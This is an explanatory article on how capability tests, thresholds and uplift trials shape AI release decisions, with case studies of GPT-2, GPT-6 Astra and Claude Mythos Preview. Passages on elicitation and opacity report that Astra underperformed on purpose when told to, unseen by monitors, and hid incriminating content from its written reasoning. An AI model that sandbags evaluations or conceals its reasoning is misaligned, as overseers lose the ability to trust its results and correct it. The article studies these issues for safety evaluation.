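# How test results decide whether an AI system is released, restricted or released with warnings

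## The options a developer has and the tests it uses

A release decision determines who may use an AI system, in what form and under what conditions. The developer usually makes it after testing the system. It can keep the model in-house, share it with a few trusted organisations, sell access over the internet, or publish the model for anyone to download. The test results should determine which of these options it chooses.

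### From no release to open weights

Six options cover most of what developers do, here in order of openness.

| Option | Who can use the system | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| No release | Only the team that trains and tests it | There is nothing to take back |
| Internal use | The developer's own staff | Yes |
| Selected partners | Users whom the developer or a government has selected or vetted | Yes, unless partners hold their own copy |
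| Hosted service with safeguards | Members of the public, with some requests or functions blocked | Yes |
| General availability | Anyone who accepts the ordinary terms of use | Yes, if the developer hosts the model |
| Open weights | Anyone with the file and the hardware to run it | No |

The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and some fairly ordinary code has the model. Unless the developer releases the weights openly, it normally keeps them on its own servers, and users send requests and receive answers.

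A generally available model is often a hosted service with safeguards. The developer can choose how many people may use the model separately from how strong the safeguards are. When the AI company Anthropic launched its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, anyone could sign up, but classifiers (separate programs that sort requests into allowed and disallowed) passed most questions on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

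Fable 5 is also the clearest case of a developer reversing a release. Anthropic released the model on 9 June. On 12 June the US government ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched the model off for every customer. Access returned on 1 July. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) puts the number of people affected in the hundreds of millions. If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, it could not have withdrawn the model. Even a complete shutdown leaves users with whatever they have already got from the model, including any rival model they have trained on its answers.

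Internal use still carries risk, because a model that works on the company's own computers can do damage there. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, the company for the first time spent 24 hours reviewing a model's behaviour before it let staff use an early version widely. Anthropic later gave the model only to selected partners.

### What a release criterion consists of

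A release criterion is a rule that ties a test result to one of these options. It consists of a measurement, a threshold and an action.

Suppose a company builds Heron, a model that writes and repairs software. For the measurement, testers give Heron 40 practice computer networks and count how many it breaks into without human help. They use a version without trained refusals and give it many attempts at each network to find the most Heron can do, which is called elicitation. The bar is a number the company writes down before testing starts, say 10 networks. A level of ability set in advance, at which the developer's policy requires stronger protection, is called a capability threshold. The action, if Heron reaches the threshold, is to give access only to vetted security firms until the company has a classifier that stops other people from using the skill. Heron breaks into 14 networks, so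 the restriction applies.

If the rule sets no bar, people have to argue about whether 14 out of 40 is too high, probably with a launch date already set. Even with a bar, everyone can agree that the result is serious and release the system anyway if the rule doesn't specify an action. A bad measurement may be worse than either omission. Testers who allow Heron only one attempt per network might record 6, and the rule would then clear a dangerous system even though everyone had followed the procedure.

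OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra describes a real case with all three parts. The bar was the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy on dangerous capabilities. A model at that level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached this level and responded with stronger protection, including encryption of saved copies of the model and a check on its behaviour that could block internal use. It then released Astra broadly, so a developer may still release a model that has crossed a bar.

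Anthropic had not set a threshold in advance for restricting Mythos Preview. It decided to restrict the model after measuring a large jump in hacking ability, and noted that its written policy had not required this. The decision may well have been a good one, but an outsider could not have predicted it from the policy.

### Four questions

Testers ask four different things about a system, and a good answer to one of them says little about the rest.

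The first question is what the system can do, which the 40 practice networks measure. The second is whether anyone can tell how or why it produces its outputs. Testers probe the lack of such understanding, called opacity, with interpretability tests, which examine the model's internal computations, or by checking how far its written reasoning reveals what it is doing (its monitorability). The third is whether the model reveals private information. A model can store pieces of its training text and repeat them, and in an extraction test someone deliberately tries to make it do so. The fourth is misuse, meaning what harm a user could do with the system, given the safeguards around it and the tools that already exist.

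The risk of misuse depends on a model's safeguards as well as its capability. Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model and equally capable, but Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers to selected partners, comes with some safeguards lifted. In Anthropic's hacking evaluations, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress, though this is a best case because nobody was trying to evade them. A stranger can therefore do much less harm with Fable 5 than with Mythos 5.

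A system can pass one test and fail another. Suppose Heron's developer builds a smaller version that breaks into only 2 of the 40 networks, far below the bar, so it passes the capability test. The developer trained it partly on customers' support emails. When a tester types the opening line of one, the model completes it with the customer's name and phone number, so it fails the privacy test. A classifier that blocks hacking requests wouldn't prevent this leak.

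Real systems can also do well on one measure and badly on another. GPT-6 Astra was harder to jailbreak (trick into ignoring its safeguards) than its predecessor, which counts in its favour on misuse. But it was worse on opacity. OpenAI found that it was less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that it could underperform on purpose without the monitors noticing when testers told it to. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had trained, roughly the one that most reliably behaved as intended, but kept it from general release because of what it could do to other people's software.

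### GPT-2 and staged release

Developers began working through these choices in public in February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that is very modest by today's standards. It had 1.5 billion parameters and had learned to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. It could continue a prompt coherently for a page or more, although getting a good sample took a few tries and it sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, so it withheld the full model and published a much smaller one. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company called this decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

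Under staged release, a developer widens access in steps and gathers evidence between them. OpenAI adopted this approach for GPT-2 in May, after initially refusing to release the full model. It published the model's weights in four sizes over nine months: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Selected partners could study the larger versions before their public release.

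The gaps between stages were meant to give OpenAI time to learn how people used each model and with what results. Before the May release, OpenAI weighed factors including how easily people could get coherent text from each size of model, how soon others would build and publish something similar, how strong the demand was for good uses, and what evidence there was of real-world use. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a long survey of the field, says OpenAI was trying to gain time for researchers to check the model for bias and for everyone else to prepare for misuse and get used to such models. The survey also proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access at the partner stage, so that outside auditors need not fear losing access when they publish something unflattering.

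In November OpenAI reported that a team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had further trained GPT-2 on four ideologies and shown that extremists could adapt it to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on the detector alone. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, but conceded that it could not know of every threat.

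Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found GPT-2's text. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07 out of 10, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI wrote that the small size of the last increase made it more inclined to release the full model. So the company compared the full model with the version it had already published, rather than with a score fixed beforehand. With this method, small increases can add up to a large one without any single increase looking alarming.

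MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI considered both the staging and the partnerships worth repeating because they had helped the company anticipate malicious uses. That seems fair, but other groups had released larger language models by the time of the last stage, and OpenAI said it continued partly to give the community a test case. GPT-2 is decent evidence that a developer can run a staged release and learn from it, but weak evidence that staging prevents harm, since nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February.

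### The gradient of release and structured access

Irene Solaiman, first author of OpenAI's report on GPT-2, later sorted systems announced between 2018 and 2022 into six levels of release in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023): fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud-based (where programmers connect their own software to the model), downloadable, and fully open. The developer of a fully open system publishes everything, including the training data. A downloadable model comes without some of that, so "open weights" does not mean "fully open". Solaiman treats gating, the selection of who gets access, as a separate choice that a developer can combine with hosted, cloud-based or downloadable access.

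The paper argues that every move along the gradient has a drawback. Openness lets more people audit a system and find its faults. When Meta put its science model Galactica online with a public demo, users pointed out risks such as disinformation so quickly that the company withdrew the demo within three days. But openness also makes misuse harder to trace and safeguards easier to remove. Keeping a system closed preserves the developer's control, but it also keeps power with the few large companies that can afford to build such systems. Staged release differs from the other levels because it is a move between them, and a developer can lose control of that move. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model first and publish the weights afterwards, but someone leaked the weights 12 days in.

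A year earlier, Shevlane (2022) had argued in *Structured Access* that developers were asking the wrong question when they asked which information to publish and which to conceal. A model is both information and a tool, and a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the information. Structured access is this kind of controlled, arm's-length interaction, and it requires two kinds of control. Use controls govern who may use the system and for what. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the system to escape the use controls.

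Withholding information about a model is a poor way to prevent misuse while allowing good uses, because anyone who knows enough to use the model for good generally knows enough to misuse it. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot, DialoGPT, without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its answers were often offensive. People could not use it unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of the model. For similar reasons, Shevlane does not count GPT-2 as structured access. Its smaller versions were worse at everything, including harmless uses, and nothing stopped people from modifying them. Shevlane does count OpenAI's next model, GPT-3, because users reached it over the internet and OpenAI could permit keyword extraction, forbid spam, judge social media posts case by case, and cut off anyone who broke the rules.

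An obvious objection is that keeping a model on the company's servers gives the company a great deal of power. Shevlane has two replies. The first is that governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access, just as the law forbids shops to sell alcohol to children. The second is that open publication spreads power less widely than people assume, because each user can do as they like with the model but has no say over what anyone else does with it. The second reply is stronger, because the first depends on someone building those institutions, and the company sets the terms until they do.

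### System cards

A system card is a document in which a developer reports a model's tests and the reasons for its release decision. Solaiman notes that it grew out of the datasheet, which describes what is in a dataset and how it was collected, and the model card, which summarizes a model and its known problems. GPT-2 came with a model card, while the system card for Mythos Preview is more than 240 pages long.

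Most of those pages hold test results, and very little space goes to the decision itself. The Mythos Preview card gives the outcome in its abstract. A short section headed "Release decision process" gives the order of events: the internal review, use by staff from 24 February 2026, the discovery that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and the choice to give it to a small number of partners. The same section contains the company's assessment under its formal policy, which concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Someone who read only that assessment would have expected a general release. The card notes in a footnote that the policy did not require the restriction.

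OpenAI (2026) instead opens its card for GPT-6 Astra with a safety overview, where it announces the release, the capability level the model has reached and the protections it has added. Both companies revise their cards after publication. Anthropic corrected the Mythos Preview card within a day, and OpenAI was still adding to the Astra card almost four weeks after launch, so it is worth checking the list of changes before relying on a figure.

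A developer writes its own card and chooses what to include, although outside testers contribute some of the results. The contents list of the Mythos Preview card has headings on capability, the model's internal workings and misuse, but none on personal data.

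## Capability thresholds

The capability threshold for the invented model Heron was a score of 10 practice networks out of 40. Real thresholds are usually written descriptions of what a model can do. For instance, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Nobody can safely test that directly, so the company picks harmless tests that resemble parts of the task and decides what score on each would be a warning sign.

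These scores are the "indicative thresholds" of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). One of the biology tests has 322 questions about laboratory work with viruses. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1% on it, and OpenAI set the indicative threshold at 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 55.8%, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra passed three of the four tests of this kind. As a precaution, OpenAI treated Astra as High capability, but it conceded that studies of people working in real laboratories might change that conclusion.

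A company may choose a test that poorly measures the capability described in its written threshold, or it may set the bar on that test too high or too low. OpenAI also ran four tests for the next level up in biology, three of them new, and wrote that setting a bar was difficult for each new one. It chose provisional numbers after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra fell short on all four tests, in some cases by a wide margin, which is more reassuring than a near miss would be. The scores don't settle the matter by themselves, because the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI's leaders, weighs them with everything else it knows and makes a recommendation.

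### How the three policies compare

OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI (2026) said in May that it was still the foundation of how the company manages the most serious risks. Google published the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), 3.1, in April. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. The table gives the main thresholds in shortened form.

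| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | High and Critical | Tracked and critical | One level for each of four capabilities |
| Hacking | High: automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits flaws that matter in practice. Critical: finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack given only a goal | Critical: helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | No threshold |
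| Biological and chemical weapons | High: helps novices create known threats. Critical: helps experts create a highly dangerous new one, or does all the work itself | Tracked: creates a material risk of attacks with significant harm. Critical: adds expected harm on a severe scale | Known weapons: significantly helps people with basic technical training. New weapons: replaces scarce world-class specialists |
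| AI research | High: equals a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher. Critical: improves itself, for example by producing a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Critical: has substantially sped up AI progress, or can do the work of any Google team that improves AI | Can replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers, or doubles the pace of progress |
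| Baseline for measuring help with weapons | Tools of 2021 | A world without generative AI | AI models of 2023 |

Anthropic's fourth threshold concerns AI systems that a company relies on heavily and that could plausibly sabotage its work. Google has a similar tracked level, which it calls stealth and situational awareness.

The old baselines in the last row avoid the weakness of OpenAI's GPT-2 decisions, which compared each model only with the one before it.

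OpenAI's hacking thresholds describe what a model can do, while Google's describes how much harm would probably follow. A tester can check whether a model breaks into a hardened system, but to apply Google's threshold, the tester must also forecast who would use the model, against whom, and how well the victims would defend themselves. Google deals with this partly by setting "alert thresholds" low enough to give warning before a model reaches the critical level. These can draw on test scores or expert opinion. Google's policy has no lower "tracked" level for hacking, only the critical one.

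Companies also differ in what they do when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and requires them during development for a Critical model. Google releases a model that has reached a critical level only after an internal body has accepted the remaining risk based on a "safety case", a structured argument that the system is safe enough. Anthropic lists what it plans to do at each threshold and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. It does not promise to follow the industry recommendations unless other companies do too.

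### Why Anthropic moved to an overall assessment of risk

Anthropic's earlier policies required a yes-or-no decision at each threshold about whether a model needed the protections of a given "AI Safety Level". The company described its tests by whether they could "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it had also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Version 3, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic must still address whether a model has crossed each threshold, but it puts more weight on a Risk Report, published every three to six months. The report covers what its models can do, how they might cause harm, how well the protections work and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk.

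The change was made partly because it had become hard to give a yes-or-no answer on whether a model had reached a threshold. Two weeks before version 3, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out with confidence that a model had reached its main threshold for automated AI research, and that this took more subjective judgement than the company liked.

The problem had become serious by the time Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, the first model with a system card under the new policy. One test measures how much a model can speed up the training of a small language model. Anthropic had treated a fourfold speed-up as equivalent to four to eight hours of human work. Mythos Preview achieved almost 52-fold, and a model from the previous year had already achieved 16-fold. A staff survey was also largely inconclusive. One of 18 respondents thought Mythos Preview could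 already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months' work on the software around it.

Anthropic also combined hundreds of benchmarks into one index and found that its models had recently been improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it divided the period. Most of that range is above the threshold of a doubling in the pace of progress. But only acceleration caused by AI counted toward the threshold, and Anthropic concluded that human researchers had produced the gains. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with the people involved, but it could not publish the details. Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, mainly because the model did not seem close to replacing senior staff in daily work, but it was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for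 any earlier model.

Anthropic's other reason was that the danger to society depends on all developers together. It argued that if one careful company stops while careless ones carry on, the careless ones determine how fast development proceeds, and the careful company loses its chance to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. It kept a narrower promise to delay as needed if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon.

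Difficulty in measuring a threshold is a good reason to publish the whole assessment instead of a verdict, but not to drop a promise to pause. If anything, a company that cannot tell how dangerous its model is has more reason to wait. Only the argument about competitors supports dropping the promise, and its strength depends on whether one company's pause would leave the world less safe, which is hard to know in advance. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that Anthropic had broken promises many people relied on when making important decisions, and described flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. Flexibility makes it harder for outsiders to hold a company to account, because they can only disagree with its judgment that a risk is acceptable, whereas they could show that it had crossed a fixed threshold without acting.

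### How OpenAI reached its finding on Astra

OpenAI kept its levels, and in August 2026 it had to apply the highest one, Critical. After a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, it concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, which was still in development. It published this conclusion the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

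The phrase "cannot rule out" reverses the usual burden of proof. OpenAI acted because it lacked good evidence that Astra was safe, whereas a company would normally carry on until it had evidence that a model was dangerous. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, extended its monitoring and increased its testing. This approach makes sense when waiting for proof is risky, as it is with a model that could attack the computers on which its developer is testing it. However, a developer can almost never rule anything out completely, so the decision depends heavily on how much doubt it will tolerate. OpenAI gave no figure for this.

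According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking ability. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI's partial pause was the halt its policy required. The 2025 framework calls for a halt to further development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified adequate standards of protection. OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. Neither its August announcement nor its September one mentions such an update or gives a date on which it specified the standards.

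On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold. Part of the evidence came from ExploitBench, a public benchmark built on 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives each flaw along with the developers' fix and tries to turn the flaw into a working attack. Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tested.

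This is less impressive than it sounds because a model may have seen the answers to a test during training (contamination), in which case a high score partly measures memory. OpenAI found something similar with Astra. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different flaw from a later year and exploited that instead. OpenAI warned that the results might be inflated.

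OpenAI therefore built a replacement test from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra succeeded much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used far less text. It also found and exploited two unreported flaws. The new test largely removes the concern that Astra could rely on memory. However, all 20 flaws are in the same piece of software, and OpenAI ran the test in a configuration meant for defensive security work, not in the ordinary product.

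Both benchmarks start from known flaws, whereas the Critical threshold is about finding unknown ones and exploiting them without help. To test for this, OpenAI's own security experts had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. The experts could supervise for safety and check the results, but they could not offer ideas. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences, so they had Astra try the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. The operating system took less than 12 hours.

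Irregular, an outside company that tests AI systems for their hacking ability, got a more mixed result. It gave Astra 226 challenges involving real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Some of the successes used previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven challenges in the hardest group.

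OpenAI's threshold refers to "many" hardened systems, but its expert assessments describe two. There is strong evidence that Astra was far better than its predecessor, but weaker evidence that it met the "many" requirement. OpenAI was probably right to classify it as Critical anyway. Classifying a High model as Critical causes some delay and extra checks, while the opposite mistake could release a model that breaks into well-defended systems with too little protection for the public. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, having told users that the model's most advanced hacking abilities would at first go only to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

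### Why a failed test does not prove inability

Irregular's tests ran without access to the public internet, while OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access, its highest reasoning setting and up to 64 helper agents working in parallel. These different conditions may partly explain why their results differed. A success shows that a model can do a task, but a model that fails may still be able to do it under other conditions.

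When a model scores low, weak elicitation is the first thing to suspect, meaning that testers may not have drawn out its full ability. OpenAI's policy treats the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after the tests are over. Google warns that outsiders may put far more effort into drawing out an ability than its own testers did. Testers can also miss basic techniques. When Anthropic reviewed its own work in 2024, it found that some of its evaluations had not used standard methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers.

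Refusals can also hide an ability. OpenAI has a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, with a threshold of 80%. Astra scored 63.3%, low enough to appear safe, but it had refused many of the questions. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%. The true figure must lie between the two, since Astra would presumably have got some of the refused questions wrong. The higher score is the better guide for a decision about risk, because a user who gets around the refusals also gets the knowledge.

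A model might also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its score fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. A threshold set between those scores would have given opposite results for the same model. Astra underperformed because testers told it to, which is very different from choosing to. But since OpenAI's monitors can miss sandbagging, a low score is weaker evidence than it used to be that a model lacks dangerous knowledge.

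Suppose the testers elicit everything well and the model is trying its best. Chance can still mislead them. Say Heron attempts 20 break-ins and fails at all of them. If its true success rate on such tasks is *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability of 20 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^20. To find the highest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, set the probability to 5% and solve:

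(1 − *p*)^20 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

Heron had no successes in 20 attempts, which puts the 95% upper bound on its success rate at about 14%. It could succeed at one such task in seven and still have about a 5% chance of failing all 20.

This matters because an attacker can usually try again. If Heron's true success rate is 10%, there is a 12% chance that 20 tests will produce no successes, but an attacker who makes 50 attempts is more than 99% likely to succeed at least once. To bring the upper bound down to 1%, the testers would need about 300 attempts without a success. Running that many takes little effort for multiple-choice questions but a great deal for tasks that take a day each. Irregular's hardest group had only seven challenges, and if they are a fair sample of their kind, seven failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 35%.

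The calculation assumes that the test tasks resemble the ones that matter, and it accounts only for chance. If the elicitation was weak or the model held back, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise, but the estimate is still too low.

### Tests that are too easy

The opposite problem is saturation, when the best models score so close to a test's maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. Saturation led OpenAI to retire both benchmarks it used to assess High hacking ability, and the company is considering retiring two of its four biology tests for the High level. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes the same problem at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. In November 2025, the institute estimated that hacking ability was doubling every eight months. By February it had cut that estimate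 to 4.7 months, and then Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 beat even the faster trend. A newer version of Mythos later cleared every attack simulation the institute had.

A saturated test is still somewhat useful, since a model that fails an easy test is less likely to manage a harder task. But once every new model passes, the test provides very little evidence about whether any of them has reached the threshold. A company then has to find harder tests or rely on judgement. Anthropic relied on judgement for Mythos Preview, and admitted that its remaining methods, such as extrapolating noisy trends and collecting impressions from staff, involved more fundamental uncertainty.

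A benchmark can saturate well below 100%. Researchers at Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that about 5% of the tasks in one hacking benchmark had descriptions too vague to work from. In another, the benchmark's creators estimated that only 60–70% of the flaws allowed the required attack. A score of 65% on the second benchmark might therefore be close to the highest possible score, but a reader who didn't know this would think it mediocre.

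### The decision on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's best-known restriction was its decision in April 2026 to keep Mythos Preview from general release. Its policy had no threshold for hacking and did not require the restriction. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to partner organisations that maintain important software and limited them to security work. It reasoned that the model's hacking ability would help defenders repair software and attackers break into it, and it wanted defenders to have the model first.

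By 20 May, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) was reporting that security specialists had reacted in a more measured way than governments, and that some of them thought the response overblown. However, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which reports tests by the UK's AISI, found continued progress on isolated hacking puzzles and a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

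Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) tries to answer its title question from public evidence. It separates finding flaws from exploiting them, two skills that the public debate had often treated as one.

The review found a large jump in models' ability to exploit flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two models had looked similar in earlier comparisons partly because several of the benchmarks were nearly saturated and partly because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Anthropic gave to its partners.

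The review was much less sure about Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, publicly recorded serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. However, Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for this work, and with so much more searching, older models might have found many of the same flaws. Evidence from curl, a heavily audited piece of software for transferring data, suggests the same. Its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools, and Mythos Preview found just one further minor flaw, along with four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage probably lay in raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws were serious.

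These findings reasonably support Anthropic's decision. An attacker needs both skills, so a big improvement in the second matters even if the first has barely changed. Epoch AI itself thought that, with wide access, people would probably have to patch software much faster to avoid a large rise in successful attacks. The seven-month figure also suggests how long a restriction like this can be useful. At the usual rate of progress, other models would have reached the same level by about November, or sooner if they also ran ahead of the trend. The restriction gave people time for repairs but could not have kept the ability scarce for long.

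Anthropic's most important release decision of the spring had no basis in its policy on dangerous capabilities, which remains awkward. One defence is that a threshold sets only a minimum. On 2 April, five days before the Mythos Preview announcement, Anthropic had clarified that it could take measures such as a pause even when its policy did not require them. People write thresholds before they know what the next model will be good at, so they will sometimes miss a capability that turns out to matter, and it would be foolish to release a model only because the policy did not forbid it.

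Anthropic's policy had no threshold for hacking when the company held back Mythos Preview, so Anthropic was also free to release the model. A threshold is most useful when a company would rather not act, because the company must then apply the protection it promised or be seen to break its word. Mythos Preview didn't test this, since Anthropic was willing to restrict the model anyway. A company with a rival about to launch and investors to satisfy might not be. Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important. That principle is reasonable, but version 3.4 still had no threshold for hacking, three months after the company had judged a model's hacking ability too dangerous for general release.

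Having a threshold also does not necessarily lead to a stricter outcome. OpenAI released Astra broadly two days after finding that it had crossed one. The threshold did require OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards before release, and its published definition gave outsiders a way to check the finding, although the word "many" in that definition is awkward. People who disagree with Anthropic's decision have no such definition to cite.

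## Misuse potential and marginal risk

Misuse potential is what a particular person could achieve with a model, and it varies greatly from person to person. Heron, an invented model, can break into 14 of 40 practice networks, whoever uses it. It would only save time for a professional hacker who can already break into 14, but a beginner who can't break into any could gain a lot.

Whether a capability leads to actual harm depends on users' skill, materials and intent, the alternatives available to them, and the defences they face. A user needs enough skill to ask useful questions and notice wrong answers. Even with good instructions, they may still lack a laboratory, chemicals or manual skill. Few people want to cause serious harm, so the number of attempts may stay small even if the model makes each one easier. Some of those who do could get the same help from a textbook, a search engine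 or an older model. An attack can still fail if the victim has patched the software, or if a company that makes DNA to order checks what its customers are buying.

### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial measures how much better people do a harmful task, or a safe stand-in for one, with a model than without it. Researchers recruit people who resemble the attackers they worry about and divide them at random into two groups. Both groups get the same task, time and baseline tools, usually the internet without AI, and one group also gets the model. Graders who don't know which participants had the model then score the results. If 10% succeed without the model and 15% with it, the uplift is five percentage points, or a factor of 1.5.

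The largest public trial in a physical laboratory took place in Massachusetts in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on 153 people with very little laboratory experience. An independent statistician assigned 77 of them to use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI alongside the internet, and 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, was one of the funders, but none of the funders had authority over the design.

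Four people with the models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five without them (6.6%), but the trial was too small to show whether the models helped. It was designed for success rates of about 40% and 19%, and with so few successes it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five tasks and generally got further through the steps. Pooling all the tasks afterwards gave an estimated uplift of about 1.4 times, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have hindered people slightly or more than doubled their success. A tenfold uplift is very unlikely. Both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

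When biology tasks were done entirely on a computer, novices did far better with AI models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems and up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not using them well. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

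Both studies used models from about the middle of 2025, so the difference probably comes from the tasks. In a written test, the model can do most of the work and a novice can get credit for copying its answer, whereas in a laboratory the novice has to do the work. A developer that relies on written tests is therefore likely to overestimate what beginners can do in practice. But laboratory trials are slow. The results of this one came out six months after it ended, by which time developers had newer models, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case.

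### The biology trials on Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic ran two trials on Mythos Preview before deciding who could use it. The participants were biologists with doctoral-level training but no background in weapons, so the trials provide little evidence about beginners. The participants used a version of the model without its usual refusals.

In the first trial, each participant had 16 hours to write a complete laboratory protocol for producing a difficult virus that scientists had already described in print. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would have ruined the procedure. Anthropic had decided that an average below 1.8 critical failures per protocol would be notable.

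| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5, in an earlier trial | 10 | 5.6 |
| Mythos Preview working alone | 5 | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group of six who had only the internet. Still, even the best protocol had two critical failures, so none would have worked as written. The groups were so small that a difference of one failure between models doesn't mean much. People who used Opus 4.6 did worse than those who used the older Opus 4.5, perhaps because they had three days instead of four to fit in their 16 hours, or perhaps by chance.

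In the second trial, ten participants spent up to 16 hours planning a biological catastrophe, and outside experts graded the plans. They judged that no plan was both greatly improved by the model and likely to succeed. The model tended to elaborate on participants' unworkable ideas without challenging them. Anthropic reports no internet-only group for this trial, so the finding about the model's contribution depends on the graders' opinions.

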